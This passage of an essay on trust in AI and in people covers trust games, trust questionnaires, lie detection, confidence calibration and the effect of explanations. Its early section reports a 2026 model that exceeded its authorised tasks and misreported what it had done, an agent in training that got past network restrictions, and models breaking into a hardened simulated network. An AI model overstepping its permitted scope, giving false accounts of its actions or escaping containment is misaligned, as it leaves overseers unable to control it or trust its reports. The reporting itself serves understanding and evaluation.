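The question of which model has more integrity may have no general answer. A company choosing between the two would learn most from tests that resemble its own work. An office that wants help with email can mostly ignore the first two rows of the table, but someone worried about rare disasters should give them much more weight.

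### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

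Of the cases here, this is probably the clearest evidence of poor integrity in the behavioural sense, because unclear instructions might explain why a model does too much but not why it reports falsely on what it did. OpenAI described the problem without giving rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

The model had also improved at finishing difficult jobs. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An error message and a refusal of access both block an agent from its goal, and training that rewards persistence may teach it to get around both. If so, the same training can make an agent more competent and less trustworthy.

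The decision is also evidence about OpenAI. Giving up a planned release requires a sacrifice, so it is more convincing than a statement of principle. But the company judged its own tests by its own standard, and one good decision is the weak kind of evidence that Reeder and Brewer described.

OpenAI also had a containment failure that month, with a different model. It shows that monitoring limits damage only if somebody acts on the alerts in time. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

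By December, AISI had evidence that containment was becoming harder. It asked models to take control of a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. One success would have shown that a model could do it under those conditions. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent, but even at that rate the model would succeed in most runs.

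The models had been told to break in, so their success isn't evidence of bad conduct. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security staff were defending the network, and that a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Real organisations may therefore be harder to break into. But developers also rely on network defences to contain models whose integrity they can't yet measure, and a model that can defeat such defences when told to might also do so unprompted. AISI ran this test with the internet switched off.

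## What questionnaires and trust games measure

Few people who use AI agents will ever read an AISI report, so most form their own opinions of the machines. Researchers measure those opinions by asking people about them or by observing what people are willing to risk. They developed both methods to measure trust between people and later adapted them for machines.

### The trust game

Two strangers, Maria and Tom, each start with $10. Maria decides how much of hers to send to Tom, the experimenter triples it, and Tom decides how much to send back. Suppose Maria sends $6. It becomes $18, so Maria has $4 left and Tom has $28. If Tom sends back $9, Maria ends up with $13 and Tom with $19, and both have more than they started with. If he sends back nothing, she is left with $4.

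They play once and never learn each other's names, so Tom loses nothing by keeping it all. If both of them cared only about money, Maria would foresee this and send nothing. Hardin's encapsulated interest gives her no reason to trust Tom either, because they have no relationship that he would want to keep. Economists therefore treat the sum Maria sends as a measure of trust and the share Tom returns as a measure of trustworthiness.

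Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran this game with 32 pairs of students in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). According to EconPort's summary of the paper for economics students, 30 of the 32 senders sent something, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Twenty-eight receivers had partners who sent more than $1. Twelve of these receivers returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. On average, the senders lost about 50 cents.

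Berg and her colleagues then showed a summary of these results to 28 new pairs. The new senders sent about as much as before, $5.36, but gained $1.10 on average because receivers returned more. The improvement was significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it could be due to chance.

The sum Maria sends depends on more than trust. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) points out that people may send money because they enjoy being kind, and that senders often don't profit from trusting. If Maria would have given Tom $2 even if he couldn't return any of it, only the other $4 depends on what she expects of him. A researcher can estimate the gift with a version of the game in which the receiver can't send anything back. The effect of attitudes to risk is harder to subtract. Someone who dislikes risk may expect a fair return and still send very little.

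### What the survey question predicts

Surveys usually measure trust by asking whether most people can be trusted or whether you can't be too careful. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) compared answers to standard questions like this one with behaviour in two experiments. The answers predicted people's trustworthiness much better than their trust in others. The best predictor of trust in the experiments was how trustingly people had behaved outside them. An earlier version of the paper, *What is Social Capital?*, adds that some people seemed persistently more trusting but didn't say so in surveys.

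Perhaps people answer the question by thinking about themselves. Someone who would return the money may find it easy to believe that others would too. The question also asks only for a belief about most people, while sending money depends on generosity and willingness to take risks as well. A single question is a crude measure, but noise in the answers can't explain why they were linked much more strongly to trustworthiness than to sending money, because it would have weakened both links. Longer questionnaires have sometimes predicted trusting behaviour better.

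Glaeser and colleagues also found that people in these experiments were more trustworthy when they were socially closer to their partner and less trustworthy when the partner was of a different race or nationality. So even the share that Tom returns partly reflects who his partner was.

### Playing the game with a machine

Some researchers have put an AI system in Tom's place. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology of trust in AI, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) doubt that the game works with an AI player, because AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do.

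Tom's choice is informative because he would like to keep the money. A program with no use for money gives up nothing by returning it, so a generous return doesn't show that it would resist a real temptation. A language model may also have learned from its training text what a fair player is supposed to do.

Maria also has little reason to be kind to a program. If she sends Tom $6, including $2 as a gift, and sends the program $4, she may trust them equally, but a researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that she trusts machines less. And if she thinks the company that made the program will get whatever the program keeps, her $4 partly reflects how much she trusts that company.

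Miller describes a better game for machines, named after the trust fall, in which people fall backwards and rely on others to catch them. Participants first observe or use a program, then choose for each new problem whether to rely on its answer or solve the problem themselves. Their risk depends on the program's competence, and researchers don't have to assume that the program wants anything.

### The main scales

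Questionnaires are cheaper, and most research on trust in machines uses them. Three kinds are especially common.

| Scale | What it scores | Sample items |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) | One total from 12 items | "The system is reliable"; "The system is deceptive" (scored in reverse) |
| Inventories adapted from Mayer and Davis's scale for managers | Ability, benevolence and integrity | "The robot is capable of performing its tasks"; "The robot is concerned about my welfare"; "Sound principles seem to guide the robot's behavior" |
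| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (Malle and Ullman) | Performance trust and moral trust, each with subscales | "Skilled"; "Can count on"; "Authentic"; "Has integrity" |

The trust in automation scale combines ratings of performance and honesty into a single total, which can hide important differences between programs. Suppose there are equally many items about each, and someone gives a program 6 out of 7 on every performance item and 2 on every honesty item. The average is 4, the same as for a program rated 4 on every item, but a hospital would want to treat the two programs very differently.

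The adapted inventories measure the qualities separately, but adapting them can weaken the measurement. Employees used the original scale to rate "top management", and some of its statements make little sense for a robot. In one version, researchers dropped the statements about justice and fairness and kept only three for integrity. One of the three is about whether the robot acts consistently, which Mayer and colleagues had said is not enough for integrity.

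To develop the newest version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure, researchers asked people to sort 41 words and phrases about trust into as many piles as they liked. Malle reports in *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* that 74 per cent made at least four piles, and that the words fell into five clusters. Competence and dependability make up performance trust, while ethics, transparency and benevolence make up moral trust. The sorting shows that people distinguish between the words, but not that they can tell whether a machine has one of these qualities and lacks another. Malle also reports that ratings of people, robots and AI respond to evidence about the particular quality being rated, which is closer to what a user of the scale needs to know.

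### What internal consistency shows

Developers of a scale usually report its internal consistency, a form of measurement reliability that reflects how strongly people's answers to its items correlate. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If the items have equal variances, alpha follows the same formula that relates a medical examination's reliability to its number of cases, with items in place of cases.

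Everett and colleagues list a three-item scale with an alpha of .97, which requires the items to correlate at about .92. Two of the items are "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable", and people evidently gave nearly the same answer to both. The scale is very consistent, but its items are almost the same question, so using all three adds little information.

Selecting items for consistency can make a scale look better than it is. *A new metric scale for measuring trust towards holographic intelligent agents* (Huang and Wild, 2021) began with 104 statements about holograms that assist people. Fifteen judges rated how favourable each statement was to the concept of trust. The study kept the statements whose ratings correlated at .6 or more with the judges' total scores, then chose the 11 that best separated high-scoring judges from low-scoring ones. With 15 judges,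 a correlation of .6 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .85, so a different panel might well have led to different statements. The procedure also assumes that the total measures trust, and nobody checked whether people who scored a hologram highly would rely on it. The final scale includes "The hologram is compassionate" and "The hologram feels real to me", so a vivid hologram could score quite well even if it gave terrible advice.

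### Questions that people think don't apply

*Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues, 2021) let people say when a trust question, such as whether a robot is sincere, did not apply. The study asked 78 people to imagine a robot that wandered into the wrong room while guiding them through an office and later, during a fire, beckoned them away from an exit sign. Each person then filled in one of four questionnaires, with the extra options "non-applicable to this robot" and "non-applicable to robots in general".

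People who used an earlier version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure to rate the robot's sincerity and ethics said on average that 34 per cent of the items didn't apply to robots in general. Nearly half said this of "principled", and 43 per cent said it of "truthful". On average, people said that 7 per cent of the capability and dependability items didn't apply.

People who did answer had very different reasons for their ratings. One person couldn't see how a robot could be disingenuous, and people who reasoned this way often strongly agreed that the robot was genuine. Others gave low ratings because robots have no feelings, and some were rating the programmer instead of the robot. Two people who both thought the robot had no inner life could therefore give ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

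A second experiment suggests that deleting the disputed words would be a mistake. Some participants again read about the fire, while others read about a humanoid robot that promised not to freeze their spaceship in a computer game, froze it anyway, and apologised. Participants considered 19 per cent of the sincerity and ethics items inapplicable to robots in general after the fire story, and 4 per cent after the game story. It makes sense that "honest" would seem more applicable to a robot that has just broken a promise, but the two robots differed in several ways, so the broken promise may not be the whole reason.

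When Chita-Tegmark and colleagues removed the extra options and made people answer every item, the average scores hardly changed. But with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed differences of around half a point on the seven-point scale. It's also unclear what the scores mean, because people were more likely to choose "neither disagree nor agree" for items that others had called inapplicable. Someone who chose 4 might have felt moderate trust or might have been declining to answer.

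### Ratings before and after use

Researchers sometimes give people a questionnaire before they use a machine, hoping to predict who will rely on it. A popular questionnaire has 12 statements about people in general, such as "In general, most folks keep their promises". Its developers wrote it for online shopping and checked it against what people said they would do rather than what they did.

*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) used data from three experiments to test whether a trust questionnaire predicts how often people follow a robot's advice. Participants searched a series of possibly dangerous places with a simulated robot, which went in first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Entering a dangerous place without the gear meant death in the game, but putting it on took time.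 In two experiments, the questionnaire did not predict how often people followed the advice. In the third, people who scored a point higher followed it about 5 percentage points less often.

Their first choice was a better predictor. In the third experiment, people who followed the robot's first recommendation followed about 12 percentage points more of its later recommendations. This resembles Glaeser and colleagues' finding about trust between people, that past trusting behaviour predicts trusting better than general opinions do. But the first choice doesn't show why a person made it. Someone may ignore the robot because she distrusts it, or because she is afraid of dying and puts the gear on whatever it says.

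How much someone trusts people is a limited guide to how much they trust machines. Everett and colleagues cite English data in which the tendency to trust people correlated at about .45 with the tendency to trust automation. The correlation was weaker in Germany and Singapore.

Ratings after use have a different problem, which is that they may partly reflect the user's own success. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, used two of these experiments to test this. The researchers had scripted the robot's correct and incorrect advice, so participants working with the same version got different results only because they made different choices. Even so, those who chose better rated the robot as more benevolent. After allowing for the version of the robot and how often a person followed its advice, each extra correct choice went with a rise of 0.13 points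 on the seven-point scale in one experiment and 0.10 in the other. Five more correct choices would therefore go with a benevolence rating about half a point higher.

Better choices went with higher ratings of integrity in only one experiment, and the evidence about ability was weak. The benevolence ratings also reflected more than the user's own conduct, since adding people's choices to the analysis explained only about 5 per cent more of the variation in one experiment and 9 per cent more in the other. The data are correlational, so attentive people might have both made better choices and noticed more to like about the robot. Still, a company that surveys its users after a task should expect some of them to praise or blame its program for their own decisions.

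### Whether each kind of machine needs its own scale

Researchers use separate questionnaires to measure trust in managers, robots, automation and holograms, which makes results hard to compare. *Old Wine in New Bottles* (Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert, 2024) presents both sides of the dispute over whether separate scales are necessary. Supporters of separate scales argue that trust in technology has different grounds from trust in people, and that asking about a plain machine's goodwill will confuse respondents and make their answers less predictive of behaviour. Critics point out that the items in the three most popular scales look much alike, and that most fit under ability, benevolence or integrity.

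Esterwood and colleagues conclude that there is no compelling reason to prefer one scale over another, because nobody has shown that any scale works better for one kind of agent than for another. They rightly call for a direct comparison, but similar wording is weak evidence that two scales measure the same thing. For example, they count "I am familiar with the agent" as an item about ability, though people can be familiar with a program that doesn't work. The answers about sincere robots also show that people can interpret identical wording differently.

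Researchers could test whether machines need their own scale by having the same people rate a human and a machine doing the same job on several scales, then checking which scores predict which one they rely on. If one scale predicts reliance equally well for both, a special scale for machines would add little.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

People may report more trust than their behaviour shows, or less. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. They also describe a cross-cultural study, not yet peer reviewed, in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

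A good argument can persuade someone who doesn't trust its source, because she can assess the argument herself. If that explains the second result, the people in the study were not being inconsistent, and a change of mind is a poor measure of trust. The result is more worrying if people changed their minds without weighing the reasons. Everett and colleagues mention some evidence of this too, since people have followed moral advice from AI that came with no good reasons. In that case, a survey showing widespread distrust would lead us to underestimate the advice's influence.

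What people mean by trusting a machine also depends on the machine. In a study of 20 AI systems, also not yet peer reviewed, judgements of performance predicted overall trust in Google Maps better than judgements of morality did, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. This makes sense, because someone who objects to a drone choosing its targets won't be reassured that it hits them more accurately. In a meta-analysis that the review cites, performance likewise predicted trust in self-driving cars better than trust in chatbots. Respondents who are asked about "AI" in general have to choose which kind of system to consider.

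Self-interest also affects the answers. According to the review, people are less likely to consider an AI's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it. They also trust self-driving cars that protect their passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, though a pedestrian might rate the two cars the other way around.

### Comparing countries

One global survey asked 48,340 people about AI, and almost half said they were willing to trust it. If the respondents were a random sample, that figure would be accurate to within half a percentage point. But a large sample can't fix an ambiguous question, and people's answers depended on the kind of AI they were asked about. They trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI that manages staff.

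A separate review by Dang and Li of more than 500 studies compared average trust in AI across countries on a scale from 0 to 100. Everett and colleagues report that the averages ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia. Singapore and Iraq were also high, Germany and Japan were low, and the United States and Canada were in between.

Differences this large may well be partly real. For instance, people who expect their government to regulate AI competently have a reason to trust AI more. But Everett and colleagues warn that the samples may not be comparable, that people in different countries use rating scales differently, and that the items may lack measurement invariance. A scale has measurement invariance if people with the same level of trust give the same answers on average, regardless of country.

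A habit of agreeing with statements could greatly distort comparisons between countries. Suppose people in one country tend to answer a point higher on a seven-point scale, whatever the statement. If every statement is favourable to the machine, their average rises by a full point, or about 17 on the scale from 0 to 100, which is half the difference between Spain and Malaysia. The trust in automation scale has seven favourable statements and five unfavourable ones, so the same habit would raise its average by only about a sixth of a point. The hologram scale has no unfavourable statements to offset the habit.

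Even a perfect comparison would describe the people of the two countries and not their machines. Spaniards and Malaysians can use the same chatbot, which is no more trustworthy in Malaysia than in Spain.

### When ratings say something about the machine

A trust score measures the attitude of the person who gives it. To find out whether that person's trust is calibrated, a researcher also needs to know how good the machine is. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes several studies that compared people's ratings and choices with a machine's known success rate. In one, the researchers considered trust in a robot appropriate if people's ratings and the share of its recommendations they followed both matched how often it was right.

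That standard has a flaw. Suppose a robot is right 80 per cent of the time about whether a room is safe, and a user can't tell when it is wrong. If she always follows it, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. If she follows it in a random 80 per cent of cases and does the opposite in the rest, she will be right in only

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent

of them. Following 80 per cent of the advice is ideal only if the advice she rejects is the advice that is wrong. In one of Gurney and colleagues' experiments, the weaker robot's mistakes all consisted of calling a dangerous place safe. A sensible user would have believed its warnings and been wary of its reassurances, and a single compliance rate would miss this. Researchers therefore need to record which advice people followed, as well as how much.

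According to Miller, a study of calibrated trust needs a task with a measurable result and participants who know they have something to lose and are free not to rely on the machine. Researchers must also vary the machine's trustworthiness themselves, for instance by adding errors to one of two otherwise identical programs. Participants get to know both programs, then choose one to handle each new case without seeing that program's answer. If an explanation or a display helps them choose the better program more often, it has improved their judgement.

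This design works well for competence, because researchers can easily make a program worse at its task. To test moral trust in the same way, they would need machines that differ in integrity, such as two scheduling agents, one of which reads patient files it doesn't need. They could then see whether users rate that agent lower on honesty or ethics.

People's ratings can be good evidence about the agent they rate. The Michigan surgeons' ratings of their colleagues were good evidence because the raters understood the work, watched it being done, and gave scores that researchers could check against a register of complications. Users of a scheduling agent usually see only that their appointments are correct. However well the questionnaire is written, they will give the same score to two agents that make the same appointments but open different files, unless somebody shows them which files each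 agent opened.

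## How the presentation of a person or machine changes trust

Users who can't see which files a scheduling agent has opened must judge it by what they can see, such as its name, how sure it sounds and whether it gives reasons. People judge strangers in much the same way. Some of these cues are related to competence or honesty and others hardly are, but people respond to both. Machines add a further problem because a company chooses nearly all of a machine's cues, while people can choose only some of their own.

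### Faces and human-like machines

In *First impressions*, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people unfamiliar faces for as little as a tenth of a second. In each of five experiments, participants judged one trait, such as trustworthiness or competence. Their judgements correlated highly with those people made with no time limit. Seeing a face for longer didn't significantly raise the correlation, though it did make people more confident.

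Quick and slow judgements of faces agree, but both could be wrong in the same way. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* reports that around half of the participants in British, Nigerian and Dutch samples at least somewhat believed that faces reflect character. Over and Cook write that first impressions of faces are rarely accurate, yet can influence hiring, criminal sentencing and elections.

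*Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022) used the trust game to test how accurately people judge trustworthiness from faces. Thirty-one students in Zurich first played as receivers. Each decided how much to give back if a sender risked 10 francs, which the experimenters would triple to 30. They returned 6.78 francs on average, so senders would lose money on average by trusting them. Then 131 other students looked at photographs of the receivers and decided whether to send each one the money.

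Looks made a large difference to these decisions. For 75 of the senders, the researchers had used software to make each face look slightly more or less trustworthy, and the more trustworthy version multiplied the odds of sending money by 2.7. The other 56 senders saw the original faces, and their choices had no detectable relation to what the receivers had returned. They earned an average of 257 francs over 31 rounds, while tossing a coin would have earned about 260 and never sending anything would have earned 310. In a second study, 266 students were paid more for accurate predictions of the returns, but they couldn't predict them either, whether or not the photographs showed hair and other features outside the face.

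Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the research on this question and found a modest correlation of .14 between how trustworthy people's faces looked and how trustworthy the people were. This may not conflict with Jaeger and colleagues' result. They used only 31 faces, so a correlation had to reach about .36 to be statistically significant, and they could easily have missed one of .14. But a correlation of .14 is of little use, and Foo and colleagues also doubt that it has any practical value. By the formula for hiring tests, if someone trusted the more trustworthy-looking half of a group of strangers, about 54 per cent of those they trusted would be more trustworthy than the median, compared with 50 per cent if they chose by coin toss.

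Jaeger and colleagues take from earlier critics a general reason to expect faces to be poor evidence of trustworthiness. If a facial feature marked out trustworthy people, a selfish person with that feature could collect the benefits of trust without returning any, and the feature would become less informative. A selfish person has to be born with the feature, but a company can quickly give any program a kind face.

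Giving a machine human features may well increase people's trust in it. Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, put people in a driving simulator with a self-driving car. Those whose car also had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more, although it drove no differently. The spacesuit that helped astronauts accept Robonaut seems to have worked in the same way. Everett and colleagues also describe virtual reality research in which people conformed to the moral judgements of AI characters just as they did to those of a group of humans.

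A machine's appearance can affect how people see it even when it has no face. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes a survey of 2,500 people about what they noticed when they judged whether to trust a website. They mentioned the look of the design most often.

### Detecting lies

A patient who asks a surgeon whether she really needs an operation may watch him closely as he answers. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths by watching or listening, without training or special aids. On average, they were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the truths, so they leaned towards believing what they heard.

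A listener's suspicion is weak evidence that a statement is a lie. Listeners judge 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of truths to be lies, so such a judgement raises the odds that a statement is a lie by a factor of only 1.2. If one statement in ten is a lie, about 88 per cent of the statements that listeners judge to be lies are true.

Science News' *Lie defectives*, a report on the same researchers' work on individual differences, says that the best individual scores at detecting lies were about 75 per cent. With so many people taking fairly short tests, guessing would have produced scores that high too, so they don't show that some people are much better at it than others. People with experience of judging lies, including those whose jobs require it, did no better than anyone else.

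Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared two explanations for why people often fail to detect lies. People may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to find. Their analysis pointed mainly to the lack of good signs, since liars and truthful people behave too much alike. They also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of .59), so judgements of honesty and ability affect each other. Patients may have less trust in both the character and the skill of an honest surgeon who explains things badly, and more trust in both if the surgeon is fluent.

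Bond and DePaulo found that people appear more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. This is a problem for innocent people under suspicion, who have every reason to want to be believed.

Judging honesty from manner alone is unreliable, but that doesn't mean lies usually succeed. Outside the laboratory, people often discover lies by checking bank statements or asking a second witness, which the people in these studies couldn't do. A written answer from a language model gives readers even less to judge by, because it has no face or voice and a false sentence can have exactly the same tone as a true one.

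### Confident advisers

Confidence is a better cue than a face, since people are often surer of things they know, but some people sound sure of everything. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, showed people forecasts by two imaginary financial advisers about whether shares would rise. The advisers favored the correct outcome equally often, but one gave moderate probabilities and the other extreme ones. Most people preferred the extreme adviser, although the moderate one's probabilities matched the results better.

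The advantage of sounding confident can disappear when mistakes come to light. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had people read testimony from two witnesses. One was confident about everything, while the other was less sure about a minor detail. At first people found the confident witness more credible. When they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about the detail, they found the other witness more credible, presumably because she had been less sure about what she got wrong.

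This is a sensible way to treat confidence, but it depends on people finding out about the error and remembering how sure the witness was. The patient with two surgeons may never learn which of them was right, so the more confident one could keep his advantage for his whole career.

### Calibration and discrimination

Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain how to check whether stated confidence means anything. If someone says they are 75 per cent sure about each of many answers, 75 per cent of those answers should be correct. In this invented example, two diagnostic programs each attach a confidence to 300 diagnoses:

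| Stated confidence | Number of diagnoses | Program A: share correct | Program B: share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 100 | 75% | 60% |
| 90% | 100 | 90% | 70% |

Program A is perfectly calibrated, and program B is overconfident at every level. The expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, with each group of answers weighted by its size. It is zero for A and (10 + 15 + 20) / 3, or 15 percentage points, for B.

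A program can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a doctor who has time to check only some of its diagnoses. Suppose a third program is also right in 75 per cent of its diagnoses, and says "75 per cent" every time. The doctor can't tell which ones to check. Steyvers and Peters therefore also consider sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This is about 68 per cent for program A and 50 per cent, the same as guessing, for the third program.

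In research described in Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, people and four language models both tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting football results. According to Steyvers and Peters, training can improve people's calibration, but there is no evidence that it makes them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Extra training can improve both in a language model, though the improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones carries over only partly to other subjects.

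### What language models know and what users think they know

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers before it produces one, but users don't usually see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the answers. They had a model explain its most probable answer to a question, then showed people the question and the explanation and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was correct.

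In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, most of which participants couldn't have answered on their own, and got 55 and 50 per cent right. A version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions and got 63 per cent right. Participants overestimated how often the models were right, and were worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations left out.

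In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that opened with language expressing low, medium or high confidence and came in one of three lengths. People believed the confident versions more. They also believed longer explanations more, even when they were no more accurate. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at explanations whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were much closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

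Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included about equal numbers of questions on which a model had low and high confidence, so the models probably scored lower than they would on an ordinary mixture. Someone who knew a model's usual accuracy would then have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. But the choice of questions can't explain why longer answers were more convincing. The models are also old by now. A newer one may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

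The model first produced an answer and then, in reply to a separate request, wrote reasons for it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Participants who treated a good explanation as a sign of good reasoning were therefore judging the reasoning by text that had played no part in producing the answer.

One remedy is to match the wording to the model's internal probabilities, but this requires access to those numbers. A developer could instead have the model state its confidence in words or percentages, though Steyvers and Peters report that such statements generally track accuracy less well than the internal probabilities do. Developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate, since an assistant whose answers are often marked as guesses may seem worse than a rival whose answers never are.

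### Watching a machine make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how seeing a machine's errors affects people's willingness to use it. In some experiments, the task was to predict how well business students had done from their admissions data. Participants first watched a statistical program make forecasts, made their own, did both or did neither. They then chose whether the program's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the program were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

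A mistake is evidence against a program, so it's reasonable to lose some trust in it, but not to choose a worse forecaster instead. Suppose the program's predictions are off by 10 points on average and a person's by 13. Nearly every prediction by either will be somewhat wrong, so someone who rejects the program for being wrong is comparing it with perfection instead of with the person, who is the real alternative. Everett and colleagues add that trust in an AI system falls quickly after errors, especially on tasks that people consider easy. Losing trust makes more sense when the task is easy, as it did with the program that mistook wavy lines for a starfish.

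Later experiments showed limits to this effect. The same three researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People also don't start out distrusting algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. The preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than others did, and were less accurate as a result.

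Many people expect a lot from an algorithm they haven't seen at work, so they are more disappointed than they should be when they see it make an error. Letting them make small corrections may help because they can then respond to errors without abandoning the algorithm.

In cockpits, the more familiar danger is relying too much on automation. In one study, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine obeyed it, although the same pilots had insisted in interviews that they wouldn't. Operators also tend to watch a system less carefully after it has worked well for a long time, so they may miss an error that should have lowered their trust. When they do notice a first failure, their trust drops sharply and recovers slowly, so someone who has relied on a machine too much for years could then start relying on it too little.

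### Explanations and published accuracy

Developers often add explanations, hoping to improve users' judgement. Everett and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether explanations increase trust, and as Miller pointed out, more trust isn't the right aim.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were favourable, or to answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from a program about as accurate as they were. People who saw explanations for the advice were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. They did no better overall than people who saw only the program's answer and its confidence.

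Liao and Sundar say there is abundant evidence that even technically sound explanations can lead people to trust a machine too much. They suggest this happens because people who lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine information carefully use quick rules instead, such as "it can explain itself, so it must know", which they can apply without reading the explanation. Novices and people under heavy mental load are more vulnerable. These are often the users who developers say most need explanations, because an expert can check the answer directly.

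Explanations could still help if they gave people something to check. If a program's output lists a shadow in one corner of the scan as the reason for suspecting a blocked artery, a cardiologist can look at that corner. An equally fluent paragraph about the causes of blocked arteries would contain no information about this patient for her to check.

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) told people how accurate a model had been in testing and then let them see how it did in practice. Both affected how much people trusted the model, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what they observed. People who see a model's results therefore don't simply accept its stated accuracy, but the patient with the heart scan never sees any results.

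Dorsch and Deroy, who think that communicating reliability is enough, mention a check that users can make without knowing the correct answers. Some screeners came to see the Allegheny child-welfare tool as unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they ran it twice on the same case. If two scores for the same case differ, at least one must be wrong. But stable scores would not show that the tool is accurate, just as they did not for the program that rated patients by height.

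### What a machine can report about its own limits

An accuracy figure describes past tests, and a user wants to know about the job in front of her. Israelsen and colleagues propose that a robot should assess its own competence for each task and report the result, a capacity they call machine self-confidence. Their running example is a delivery vehicle that has to cross dangerous territory. Before it sets off, it would report on five things:

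- whether the likely outcomes meet the standard its evaluator has set;
- whether its planning method, which may have to take shortcuts, is good enough for this problem;
- whether its model of the world and the data behind it are sound;
- whether its goals match what the user intends;
- how it has done on similar tasks before.

To assess outcomes, the vehicle can simulate the trip many times with its own planner. If the evaluator requires delivery within an hour and 900 of 1,000 simulated trips meet that limit, the results support moderate confidence. The same results may support very little confidence if the limit is half an hour. An explicit standard has an advantage over a general accuracy figure because someone must decide what counts as good enough before the vehicle leaves.

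But the simulations depend on the accuracy of the vehicle's model of the world. If a bridge has collapsed and the vehicle's map still shows it, all 1,000 simulated trips can succeed while the real one fails, so the vehicle would be very confident about a trip it couldn't complete. Checking the model is therefore a separate item on the list, but Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed methods only for outcomes and planning. They describe the problems raised by the other three items as fundamental.

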